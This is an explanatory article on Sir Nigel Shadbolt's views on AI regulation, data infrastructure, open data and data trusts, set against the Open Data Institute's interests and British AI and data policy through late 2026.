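# Nigel Shadbolt on AI regulation, data governance and public trust

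## Who Shadbolt is and where he has set out his views

Sir Nigel Shadbolt is a British computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since the late 1970s and on public data policy since 2009. He is executive chair of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company in London that he founded in 2012 with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. He sits on the council that advises the British Prime Minister on science and technology, and he chairs the University of Oxford's scheme for coordinating its AI research. Most of his public arguments are about who holds the data that AI systems learn from, on what terms others may use it, and what would give people good reason to trust the result.

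Shadbolt advises ministers from inside government and also chairs the ODI, which campaigns on data policy. The ODI answers official consultations, lobbies political parties and has publicly opposed ministers. This overlap is openly known and fairly common in British science policy, but it affects how to read almost everything below.

### Career

Shadbolt's first degree was in philosophy and psychology, at Newcastle. He told Archives of IT (2018), an oral-history project, that one of his teachers there, the logician Geoff Midgley, wanted to know how far one could explain language and human abilities as programs. In 1978 Shadbolt began a PhD in the Department of AI at Edinburgh, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Nigel Shadbolt* (2023). In the Thought Economics interview *Sir Nigel Shadbolt on Open Data & AI*, he recalled that AI was "deeply out of favour" at the time and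 said he chose it because of Star Trek, "far too much Asimov" and a wish to understand people better through computing.

Shadbolt then held senior posts at Nottingham, Southampton and Oxford. During this time he helped to start web science, the study of the web as both a social and a technical system. His Oxford research has covered benchmarks for large language models, machine learning that protects privacy, the accountability of algorithms and the data that mobile phones send out.

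His policy career began in 2009, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown appointed him and Berners-Lee as advisers on public sector information. Their work led to data.gov.uk, a government site that now gives access to tens of thousands of datasets, according to the biography in the Open Data Institute's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation*. In 2010 he joined the Public Sector Transparency Board, which oversaw the release of data across the public sector. The ODI was founded in 2012, and he was knighted in 2013.

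At Oxford he helped secure and set up the Institute for Ethics in AI, which brings philosophers together with specialists from other disciplines, policy and industry. He is also a former Principal of Jesus College, though many biographies still list the post as current.

Two appointments in 2025 brought him closer to the centre of AI policy. In February he became one of eight new members of the 19-member Council for Science and Technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed to the UK Government’s Council* (2025). The council advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on questions that cut across departments. In November Oxford made him the first chair of AI@Oxford Research. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research* (2025), his job is to map AI research across the university, promote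 it to policymakers and outside partners, and develop large bids for investment. He now has a professional duty to attract money to AI research, alongside his long-standing interest in how the state should govern AI. In his statement on the appointment, he spoke of leading in both the creation and the "responsible application" of AI.

### What the ODI does and who pays for it

The Open Data Institute (ODI) trains people, advises organisations, publishes research and tries to change policy. Its *About the ODI* describes it as independent of government, non-partisan and non-profit. Its *Annual Review The ODI in 2023* reports more than 1,800 people trained, 15 pieces of original research and contributions to ten policy consultations, including some on AI and data protection. That year the ODI also worked with the water regulator, Ofwat, and the major water companies on opening up their data.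 Three of the companies, United Utilities, Northumbrian Water and Welsh Water, publicly committed to publishing data.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) started with a core government grant of £10 million over five years, paid through the Technology Strategy Board, now Innovate UK. By late 2022, according to the institute's *The ODI five year strategy 2023–2028* (2023), government provided 15 to 20 per cent of its funding and philanthropic bodies 20 to 30 per cent, with the remaining half coming from private contracts and "other forms of grants". The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Open Data Institute* puts running costs at around £6 million a year since 2017, so the government's share would be very roughly £1 million a year. The ODI's earnings from training and consultancy are harder to estimate because its breakdown combines private contracts with grants.

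That missing number matters because the ODI recommends that organisations look after data better and also sells help with doing so. When governments take up its ideas, demand for its services probably rises. In early 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published guidelines on preparing government datasets for AI, which cite the ODI's framework, as the ODI mentioned in a Computer Weekly opinion piece, *2026 is the year we must get serious* (2026). The ODI has also worked with Microsoft for years and has announced a partnership with the software company SAP to help organisations build data infrastructure for AI.

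This interest has limits. The ODI is a company limited by guarantee, and it would reinvest any trading surplus in its non-profit work, according to the Open Data Institute's *Governance statement*. It gives away many of its reports and tools. Its founding grant did not stop it from criticising the government. In 2013, while the grant was still running, it argued against the government's decision to include the national postcode address file in the sale of Royal Mail. It is harder to test whether the ODI's commercial income influences its views. The ODI may well be right when it warns that poor data practice is costly, but the warning is more convincing when outside evidence supports it.

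The Open Data Institute (ODI) also describes itself as a "neutral convener". That seems a fair description of how it brings rival companies and public bodies together, but on data policy it takes sides and measures its influence. Its *Impact Dashboard 2024* has an indicator for influencing policymaking, with a target of three citations in speeches. Under that indicator, the ODI logged press coverage of a data manifesto that it launched in Parliament to influence the parties' own manifestos.

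### Open data, the data spectrum and data infrastructure

The terms "open data" and "data spectrum" recur in nearly everything Shadbolt and the Open Data Institute (ODI) publish. Open data is data that anyone may access, use and share for any purpose. The data spectrum runs from closed through shared to open data, according to who may use the data and on what terms. The ODI offers the spectrum as a teaching aid in *The Data Spectrum* (2020).

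A company's sales records are usually closed, so staff see them only when their work requires it and nobody outside has a right to see them. A patient's GP (family doctor) record is shared data, but closer to closed than open. Practice staff use it, a hospital treating the patient may see parts of it, and approved researchers may sometimes work with a version of it, each for a stated purpose and under a duty of confidence. A bus timetable is open if the operator publishes it under a licence that lets anyone copy it, build an app on it and charge for the app.

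Where data sits on the spectrum depends on its terms of use, not its subject matter. A table of how many patients at each practice have diabetes comes from the same GP records, but a health service can publish it as open data because it identifies nobody. A bus operator can publish its timetable and keep its takings on each route closed.

Making data open also doesn't guarantee quality. England has a national open dataset of bus routes and timetables, but the information passengers can get when planning a trip or waiting at a stop still varies considerably from place to place, according to the government's *Bus open data implementation guide*.

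The Open Data Institute (ODI) treats openness as the first option to consider and regards open data as the best foundation for everything else. It does not want all data to be open, and in *Our values* it accepts that some cannot be.

Data infrastructure is data that many services depend on, together with the standards, technology, rules and organisations that maintain it. State of Open Data's *Data infrastructure* lists components including data assets, such as datasets, identifiers and registers; the standards and technologies that give access to them; the policies on their use and management; and the organisations in charge. For buses, the assets would be the timetables and a unique code for every stop. They would need a common file format, a rule on how soon operators must publish a change, and a body that corrects wrong stop codes. Without that body, the dataset might be open and still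 become unreliable within a year or two.

Talking to Thought Economics, Shadbolt used "infrastructure" narrowly to mean the data itself, such as train times, school locations and hospital equipment. He said that most of the data a modern state runs on is of this kind, not personal data about citizens. The ODI's strategy uses the term more broadly, counting even the training of "data leaders", so it covers most of what the ODI does. A list of components is more useful than either definition because it shows a government what it has to pay for besides the data.

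### The record of his views

Shadbolt's views are easy to confuse with the ODI's because he chairs the organisation and signs forewords to its reviews. The Oxford research team he leads also contributed to the ODI's five-year strategy and its policy manifesto of September 2024, according to EWADA (2024), the team's own site. But the ODI wrote its strategy with input from its board, managers and staff. The strategy is therefore good evidence of positions he is willing to lead an organisation on, but weak evidence of how he would phrase them or how strongly he holds them.

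The best evidence of his own views is what he has told Parliament. He gave evidence to MPs on the governance of AI in February 2023 and to the Health and Social Care Committee on NHS data in June 2026. Parliament publishes transcripts of such hearings, and members can press a witness who is vague. The committee chooses the questions, though, so his leaving out a topic is weak evidence of his views on it. Newspaper reports of a hearing are less direct, because a reporter chooses which remarks to include and often rewords them.

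His most considered statement is *As If Human: Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2024 and written with Roger Hampson, his co-author on *The Digital Ape* (2018). It argues for judging what AI systems do as if a person had done it. The book has more room for qualifications than a hearing allows, but an outsider cannot tell which author supplied a given argument. Because AI changes quickly, the 2026 evidence should count for more where it differs from the book.

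Shadbolt has also written opinion articles. City AM, a London business newspaper, has published at least three, on the data that ChatGPT uses, on good data as the way to prevent an "AI dystopia", and on whether data could save the NHS. The articles are short and written to persuade. Editors usually write the headlines and summaries, so the catchiest wording may not be his.

Shadbolt speaks more loosely in interviews, and their dates matter. His Thought Economics interview is undated, but he refers in it to a current public health emergency, which places it during the Covid-19 pandemic and before ChatGPT. In it he worried about "a narrative around sovereign AI" in which countries feel bound to compete with China. The Open Data Institute (ODI) advertised a conversation with him on 16 July 2026 on topics including smaller models trained on national data and the computing power, energy and skills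 a country needs to sustain its own AI. This different emphasis doesn't establish that he changed his mind, because the ODI wrote the programme and listing a topic doesn't show what he thinks about it. He could also want domestic capability and still dislike talk of a race.

The same caution applies to webinars from the Open Data Institute (ODI). The ODI has put the July conversation online as a video, with a short introduction that presents the concentration of power in a few private companies as the subject of recent debate. That introduction is the ODI's, and only what Shadbolt says on the recording can be attributed to him. The ODI announced only that the next conversation, chaired by its head of research, June Brawner, on 25 November 2026, would cover "the critical issues shaping data and AI", which does not indicate his opinions.

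Shadbolt gave an interview called "State of the Data Nation" at every Open Data Institute (ODI) summit from 2013 to 2023, and these interviews are a source for his views. The ODI later revived the name for a webinar. *State of the Data Nation* is also the title of an ODI paper that reviews the first three years of the organisation's strategy, and it is a source for the ODI's views rather than Shadbolt's.

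Shadbolt's central claim is much the same across these sources. He argues that governing AI well requires governing the data it relies on, including where the data comes from, who looks after it and who may use it. He also thinks public trust depends on how people build and oversee AI systems, and that good intentions can't make up for doing this badly.

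## Why he treats data as infrastructure, and what data trusts would add

Shadbolt's case for treating data as infrastructure starts with the fact that AI models learn from examples, so the choice of examples shapes what they can do and where they fail. In February 2023, he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that data was the "feedstock" of algorithms and their "absolute requirement", which made a trustworthy data ecosystem "paramount". The transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), contains his full explanation.

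His example was PaLM, a Google language model. Half of its training input came from social media, he said, and anyone who knows that can guess some of its faults. He added that people always collect data for a purpose, which limits whom and what they sample. He cited crash-test mannequins, where data that leaves women out can skew road safety, and said AI makes such old gaps more urgent.

Shadbolt's argument also implies that if data does so much to determine how a system behaves, a government that writes AI rules without looking at its data rules will leave gaps. He said AI regulation would have to "dovetail" with the data bills then before Parliament. He also described how hard it is to learn where phone apps send people's data, because the apps encrypt their traffic, and suggested a rule against hiding the destination unless there was an overriding security reason. Regulators might need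 this data rule to find out what data companies use to train their models of people's behaviour.

This shows that data rules matter for AI, but not that they matter most. Shadbolt told the committee that large language models needed a huge increase in computing power as well as data, and an earlier witness, Adrian Joseph of BT, also listed better techniques. Data is also hard to control after the fact, because it is easy to copy and a company that has finished training a model can run it without the original data.

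Calling data "infrastructure" implies that it needs upkeep. Many services rely on the same address list or register of companies, but no single user has much reason to pay to maintain it. The ODI told MPs in *Written evidence submitted by the Open Data Institute (DCG0034)* that data infrastructure underpins productivity and public services, and complained that people often treat it as a mere "horizontal enabler". Civil servants have accepted part of this. *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* tells departments to judge a dataset by its context, governance and interoperability as well as its file format, and to keep overseeing it after release.

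### Who gains when data is open

At the 2023 hearing, the MP Stephen Metcalfe quoted a line Shadbolt had written, that data "should not be monopolised and controlled by those who collect it", and asked how that was going. "Mixed," Shadbolt replied. He presumed that a huge amount of the data people collect could and should be open for wider benefit, with tighter terms for personal and sensitive data, but said he was not an "open data revolutionary" who wanted everything published.

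Shadbolt reasons that people who collect data for one purpose seldom look for others, while outsiders may find uses the collectors never considered. He told Thought Economics that a broader platform of open data brings more innovation, and that it would be wrong for anyone to claim intellectual property in the periodic table. The best example he gave MPs came from the pandemic, when researchers gained permission to mine scientific papers by computer. He called the effect of sharing research data "multiplicative".

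The obvious objection is that collecting data costs money, so a company that must hand its data to rivals may collect less of it or look after it badly. When Metcalfe asked whether progress required intervention, Shadbolt acknowledged the problem by talking about "aligning incentives", but he didn't say who should pay. His presumption is easier to defend for data that taxpayers have already funded than for a company's own records.

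One of his examples is Google, which built its search engine by harvesting web pages and the links between them. Shadbolt pointed out that people had put those links there. Each link was a small judgement that another page was worth reading. Google counted these judgements and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. It couldn't have done this if the pages had been closed.

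Shadbolt used the story to argue for openness, and the ODI's account of the hearing listed Google's search among the opportunities that openness brings. But the story also suggests that openness removed only one barrier to competition. Millions of people supplied the links for free, and the public got a very good search engine, but most of the profit and the data about what people search for went to one company. Anyone could copy the links, but few could afford the computers needed to exploit them at Google's scale.

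Shadbolt seems aware of this. Straight after the Google example he asked whether data might be more valuable with "a public as well as a private good orientation". But open data, by definition, carries no restriction on who profits from it. A government that wants a share of the gains has to get it through tax, competition law or terms of access that make the data shared instead of open.

### Training data, consent and copyright

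The Google story is repeating with language models, but the people who supplied the material have much more at stake. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot that answers the question itself may not send readers back to the pages it draws on.

Data is open only when it is licensed for reuse. If a novelist puts a chapter online without such a licence, anyone can read it, but it isn't open data. Shadbolt's presumption in favour of openness therefore gives an AI developer no permission to train on her work, and it doesn't settle whether the law should require permission. At the 2023 hearing, Dame Wendy Hall, the Southampton computer scientist who gave evidence alongside him, raised the issue of copyright. She said that companies were training ChatGPT on the whole internet and compromising people's intellectual property, and that existing law should deal with it. Shadbolt's answers on intellectual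 property were instead about how far developers could explain their algorithms without giving away trade secrets.

The clearest statements from 2025 and 2026 come from the ODI, which he chairs. The introduction to its *In conversation with Sir Nigel Shadbolt* identifies the most important questions about AI as where training data comes from, who holds it, how they govern it and who gains from it. In its early 2026 article for Computer Weekly, the ODI said the government still faced "complex issues" over AI and copyright, but it did not recommend a solution.

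The same article is more definite about public data. The ODI had found that large-scale systems such as Common Crawl, whose copies of the web many AI companies use, could not reliably access much of what the government publishes. It worried that chatbots would then give people wrong advice on benefits or health. The ODI therefore wants official information to be easier for AI companies to use, though it also worries about how much power a few of them hold. These positions are compatible, but better access to official data will probably help the largest companies as much as anyone.

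On 18 March 2026, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out, under which developers could train AI on copyright works unless the owner objected. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter dated 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, noted that the government had yet to say what it would do instead. She asked which minister was now responsible, what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas of artists that was due in the summer, and when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their works online.

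### From data literacy to collective bargaining

When the committee asked Shadbolt for his top recommendation on governing AI, he chose data literacy, and told MPs not to forget "the management and organisation of the data ecosystem". The ODI defines data literacy as the ability to think critically about data and to examine the effects of different ways of collecting, using and sharing it, which is broader than technical training. Shadbolt wants it taught in schools and understood at every level of society. He told Thought Economics that societies have taught children difficult things before, such as long division, and that it would be dangerous to decide that AI is too complicated for ordinary people.

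A literate public would find it easier to spot a bad bargain, but might still be unable to refuse one. Someone who understands what a phone app does with her location must still accept the terms or go without the app. The University of Cambridge's *The Data Trusts Initiative* argues that people already have many legal rights over their data, but that using them takes considerable knowledge, time and energy. It proposes that people pool those rights in an organisation that acts for them, which is one version of a data trust.

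Shadbolt didn't mention data trusts in his interview with Thought Economics or in his 2023 evidence, even though Hall had helped to propose them. He did tell Thought Economics that people who distrust some public institutions may still trust a library, a university or the BBC, and that an organisation caught misusing data loses trust quickly. These points fit the case for independent stewards, but the ODI and others did the detailed work on trusts.

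### How a trust would handle a request

Suppose 2,000 tenants have sensors in their flats that record temperature and damp, and have placed their rights over the readings in a trust. A software company wants to train a model that predicts which flats will develop mould.

1. The company applies. It states which readings it wants, what the model is for, how long it needs access, who else will see the data and what the tenants will get out of it.

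2. The trust's staff compare the application with the trust's founding document, which allows research on housing conditions and forbids any use in setting rents or insurance premiums. They also check that data protection law permits the use. The company has asked for full addresses, and the staff cut this to the age of the building and the floor.

3. The trustees consider the request. They work for neither the landlord nor the company, and they ask a panel of tenants for its view. One tenant points out that readings taken every few minutes show when people are out.

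4. The trustees approve access to daily averages for 12 months, inside a secure system that the company cannot copy data from. They forbid resale, require the company to give the tenants free use of the finished model, and publish their reasons.

5. The trust audits what the company does and can end its access if it breaks the terms.

The last power is weaker than it looks because if the trust cuts the company off in month ten, the model has already learned from ten months of readings. The agreement has to specify in advance whether the company must then delete the model, and a trust with a small budget may struggle to find out whether it did. If the trustees are paid from access fees, they also have a financial reason to approve access.

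### The pilots, and whom a trust should serve

Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, recommended data trusts in a 2017 review for the government on how to grow the British AI industry. The Southampton paper *Data Trusts* quotes their description of them as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" to make exchanges of data "secure and mutually beneficial". Data trusts, as they proposed them, were mainly a way to get data from organisations that held it to organisations that could build AI with it.

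In 2018 the ODI found that people were using "data trust" in several senses, some of them conflicting. That October it adopted a working definition, which *Data trusts in 2020*, by its programme lead Jack Hardinges, gives as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". The ODI then ran three government-backed pilots in late 2018 and early 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city data in London, including the heating of council homes in Greenwich. The teams worked out who held useful data, who wanted it and what decisions a trust would have to make. The pilots were design exercises, and none produced a working trust. The ODI reported strong interest in the idea, but its legal advisers thought that trust law was a poor fit and that contracts or a company would suit better. Its later work has used the broader idea of data institutions, which include data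 trusts.

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge machine-learning professor, proposed a "bottom-up" version of the data trust that starts from the people the data describes. Members place their data rights in a trust, and its trustees owe them fiduciary duties, which legally oblige the trustees to put the members' interests first. The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum gathered researchers in Cambridge in September 2019 to develop this approach. According to the note of the meeting, trust law is well suited to collective action on data rights.

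The disagreement matters when interests conflict. Suppose the council asks the tenants' trust for flat-by-flat readings to plan repairs across the city. Sharing them would help thousands of people, but it would also reveal which of the 2,000 tenants are rarely at home. Under the ODI's definition, stewards could approve the request if it served the trust's purpose. Under Delacroix and Lawrence's version, trustees would have to refuse unless they could show that it served their own members. This fiduciary version gives people a much better reason to join, but it would also produce less data for AI, which may disappoint a government that adopts data trusts to help its AI industry.

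Artyushina (2021), in *The future of data trusts and the global race to dominate AI*, called "data trust" a policy buzzword and identified this tension in public policy, where governments expected stewards to protect privacy and help national AI industries at the same time. The scholarly critique *Can we trust trust-based data governance models* raises a different worry, that a trust takes the decision away from the citizen and gives it to someone who may also weigh the general interest. A tenant who joins the trust in the example could find that her readings go to a company she dislikes. Being able to switch trusts would help, but only if another exists. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) reports that people's idea of trustworthy data use varies with time and context, so a single consultation when the trust opens wouldn't be enough.

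Practical evidence is still thin. According to *AI and Data Trusts* (Lawrence, 2022), the Cambridge initiative supported three pilots and seven research projects in its first 18 months. Many organisations now do some of what people hoped trusts would do, without the full legal arrangement. Data protection law is one obstacle, since it lets people appoint an organisation to exercise their rights only in limited circumstances.

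The ODI has moved some way towards the bottom-up view. In *The infrastructure we can't afford to overlook in the race for AI* (October 2026), it asks how far data foundations should include trusted relationships and ways for communities to influence decisions, but adds that consultation should not hold up every decision. This is a much looser commitment than a fiduciary duty, and it leaves governments with the final say.

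### Data law and the National Data Library in late 2026

The data bill that Shadbolt and Hall discussed in 2023 never became law, but Parliament passed a successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act, in 2025. It provides a framework for digital identity checks and allows for "smart data" schemes, which let customers have a company pass their data to another service they choose, as open banking already does. These schemes give individuals some of the control that data trusts would give them, but each customer still acts alone.

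After the Act passed, the government was still calling for evidence on how to regulate data in the age of AI. The campaign group Privacy International posted its answer, *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2026), in September. On 30 September a new Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office, with the same powers, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

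The National Data Library is the government's main attempt to build data infrastructure for AI and research. The government announced £100 million for it in June 2025. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) describes it as a rebuilt data.gov.uk, the site that grew out of Shadbolt and Berners-Lee's work for Gordon Brown. The rebuilt site links to data on other public bodies' sites and holds none centrally.

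The site's condition in 2026 is good evidence for Shadbolt's view that data needs upkeep. In June the team tested 250,260 links and found possible errors in 89,217. Councils and NHS trusts had merged or closed and taken their websites down, and the staff who might have repaired the links had been working on other services. By November the team had cut broken links from over 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. Much of that improvement came from removing 60,818 dead links, which makes the site more pleasant to use but doesn't bring back the missing data. The figures also reflect badly on the early open data programme, which Shadbolt helped lead, because it evidently had more success in getting departments to publish data than in getting them to keep publishing it.

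The library does little for data that can't be open. In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets it had made available to accredited researchers and commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), that the site had more than 80 new collection pages and listed over 46,000 other datasets, most of which anyone could use immediately. Where a publisher has to grant a licence, the library refers the user to the publisher, and nobody tracks what happens next. The hard decisions about purpose, risk and conditions in the tenants' example would all be made outside the library.

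Responsibility for AI and for data now lies in different departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was weeks old when Shadbolt gave evidence in 2023, and Andy Burnham abolished it in July 2026, in his first week as Prime Minister. The table shows the new division, based on the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The National Data Library's position comes from *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026).

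| Responsibility | Where it went |
| --- | --- |
| AI strategy, AI in the civil service, AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, National Data Library, data protection regulator | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
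| AI and copyright | Lead minister unclear to the Commons committee in October |

On Shadbolt's argument, separating responsibility for AI from responsibility for data looks like a mistake. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across the Prime Minister's office and the business department, while the data protection regulator and the National Data Library both answer to DCMS. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned in July that the separation would make good decisions harder. The government replies that technology underpins every industry and public service, so it belongs throughout government. Having one department did not guarantee progress either. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quotes the think-tank founder Gavin Freeguard on DSIT's low morale, constant restructuring and slow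 progress in important areas.

Ball is more specifically concerned about whether a department has the power to make others cooperate. The Government Digital Service did well in its early years because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to do so, but DCMS has traditionally had little political weight. The National Data Library depends on hundreds of public bodies to keep their own data in order, and the department now in charge of it may struggle to make them do so.

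## How he would regulate AI, and how open he wants models to be

At the February 2023 hearing, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, asked whether Britain should develop its own approach to AI or aim for international consistency. Shadbolt backed Britain's "legal tradition of taking a harms-based approach" over trying to anticipate problems with "omnibus kind of regulations".

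Harms-based regulation addresses the damage a use of AI causes or threatens, rather than the technology itself. Shadbolt preferred it because nobody fully understands the unintended consequences of deploying new technologies. He had already told the MPs that AI is a general-purpose technology, which people can use for good or ill, and that lawmakers shouldn't try to imagine all its uses in advance. For example, a tenant can use a language model to write to her landlord, and a fraudster can use the same model to write to the tenant. A law against fraud covers the fraudster's letter even if lawmakers never predicted that use of AI.

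The companies that gave evidence before him also liked this approach. Comparing AI to cars, Hugh Milward of Microsoft said that if Britain regulated its use, the same rules would work for a Ford Model T and a Bugatti Veyron. Companies that build models have an obvious reason to prefer rules that fall mainly on the people who use them, though that doesn't make the approach wrong.

Shadbolt also wanted the state to prepare. He said regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Competition and Markets Authority were still working out what technical skills they needed. He called work on international standards bodies "often unglamorous" but "absolutely essential", and pointed out that China had invested heavily in it. He said Britain had an AI standard and needed a data standard to go with it. Standards matter a lot under a harms-based approach because courts need something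 to compare a company's conduct with when they decide whether it took reasonable care.

Shadbolt also wanted the government to be open about how it buys AI systems, and recalled Britain's earlier commitment to open contracting. A government can set conditions as a customer without passing a new law, so this is probably the quickest of his proposals to carry out.

He also cited civil aviation as a model. Avionics software goes through "extraordinary testing regimes" to make sure it performs as expected, he said, and Britain should think about how to "institutionalise" something similar for AI. He added that not all systems would have to meet that standard, but didn't say which ones should. His position is therefore not purely harms-based, since aviation regulators demand evidence before a plane carries passengers.

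### The case for rules before release

People who want rules before release apply the aviation argument to AI in general, or at least to the most capable models. Some harms are too large to fix afterwards. Developers also know far more about a new model than any regulator does, so it makes sense for them to produce the evidence.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law of this kind. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements that "high-risk" systems must meet before sale, and puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Shadbolt didn't name the Act when he criticised omnibus regulation. Wendy Hall told the MPs that the British plan was "a very different approach", but the contrast is less sharp than that suggests, because the Act decides which systems are high-risk largely by what people use them for.

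The Act also partly supports his doubts about foresight. It requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in that duty. One of its examples of the risk of underreporting is a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed a shorter text that covers only frontier models, the most capable ones. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Leaders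 and ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, as did the President of the European Commission, but no British minister did. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

The call has no legal force, and the pledge that governments, researchers and AI companies made in Paris on 9 November apparently has none either. According to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), they promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong.

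Shadbolt has praised a case in which people worked out rules in advance, that of the Warnock Committee. Its discussions with doctors, faith groups and the public led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, from which fertility clinics and embryo researchers must get a licence before they start. In an undated interview about generative AI, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt FREng FRS*, he said the committee showed that "it's possible to foresee outcomes through dialogue". He chose the example for its breadth of discussion and didn't propose licences for AI, but the example seems at odds with his argument that the consequences of AI are too hard to anticipate. One possible answer is that embryology is a much narrower field.

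### British AI law in late 2026

Britain has no general AI law, though Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for a handful of AI companies (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose research finds that the public wants stricter controls, and she argues that AI should be "safe before sale". The Conservative peer Lord Holmes wants a single bill covering every sector. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), he calls the current approach "wait and see, voluntary, partial" and says the country can no longer accept it.

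A Commons committee reached a similar conclusion about frontier models on 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety law. For example, the law doesn't require safety evidence before a model is released, and it gives no one the power to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It can't require a company to let it see a model before release, or to act when they disagree about the model's safety.

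The government has taken smaller steps. In a statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and said that Britain "cannot rely solely" on the companies to assess the risks. A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as granting much broader powers, with wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

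Britain is now further from passing a dedicated AI bill. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislates further. He hopes to get that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to test models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

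Reynolds and Shadbolt both resist sweeping legislation. Shadbolt argued that lawmakers can't foresee enough. Reynolds argues that Britain lacks the bargaining power, an objection that would hold even if Parliament knew exactly what to write. Better-trained regulators and new standards would help with the lack of foresight but do little for Britain's bargaining power. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

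His committee also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty might suit Shadbolt's argument better than a long list of rules or no law at all, because Parliament wouldn't have to predict each harm and developers would still have to act before one occurred. Much would depend on whoever decides which harms a reasonable developer should have foreseen, which again makes regulators' skills important.

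### What a company could disclose

A regulator has to be able to find out what a system does, whatever the law requires. Shadbolt told the MPs that treating AI systems as unexplainable "black boxes" was "a counsel of despair" and that people should demand more insight into how they reach their results. He also acknowledged that large models have "a fundamentally statistical character", so some indeterminacy will always remain. The two statements are compatible, because a lender's system might correctly put 100 applicants at a 5 per cent risk of default, yet no explanation would reveal which of them won't repay.

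Stephen Metcalfe then asked whether transparency would force developers to reveal their trade secrets. Shadbolt thought it needn't, because a company could give "a functional characterisation" of its algorithm without revealing how it had optimised it. The company might also have to meet a set of benchmarks. He also thought that a developer's advantage often lies as much in its hardware and data as in its algorithms, in which case describing the algorithm gives away less than companies fear.

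For example, a hypothetical lender might use an applicant's income, debts, missed payments and time in her current job to estimate the chance that she will default within two years, and refuse anyone above 8 per cent. The lender would tell the regulator all of this, along with whether each input raises or lowers the estimate and which groups the estimate is unreliable for, such as people new to the country. It would keep the model's learned parameters and its tuning methods to itself.

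The regulator then runs the system on 10,000 past cases that the lender has never seen, and for which it knows who repaid.

| Test | Required result | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of applicants rated at 5 per cent risk who defaulted | 4 to 6 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Reliable payers wrongly refused | Gap between men and women of no more than 2 points | Men 9 per cent, women 14 per cent |
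| Approvals that become refusals when monthly income rises by £10 | None | None |

The system fails the second test. The regulator can order the lender to fix it without seeing the parameters, and the lender has to find the cause. Perhaps the model marks applicants down for a short time in their current job, which disadvantages women who have returned from maternity leave.

Someone had to choose that test, though, and Shadbolt told the MPs that fairness has no "simple, out-of-the-box description" and depends on context and purpose. Suppose 95 of every 100 applicants in one town would repay a loan, and 90 of every 100 in another. A system that made no mistakes would approve a higher share of applicants in the first town. To make the approval rates equal, it would have to reject people who would repay in the first town or lend to people who would default in the second. Making the system transparent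 would not settle which kind of equality the law should require.

The benchmark can also be biased. A lender knows whether someone repaid only if it gave them a loan, so if its staff used to refuse women with career breaks, the 10,000 cases will include very few of these women. This is the same problem as Shadbolt's crash-test mannequins, except that here it affects the test as well as the product.

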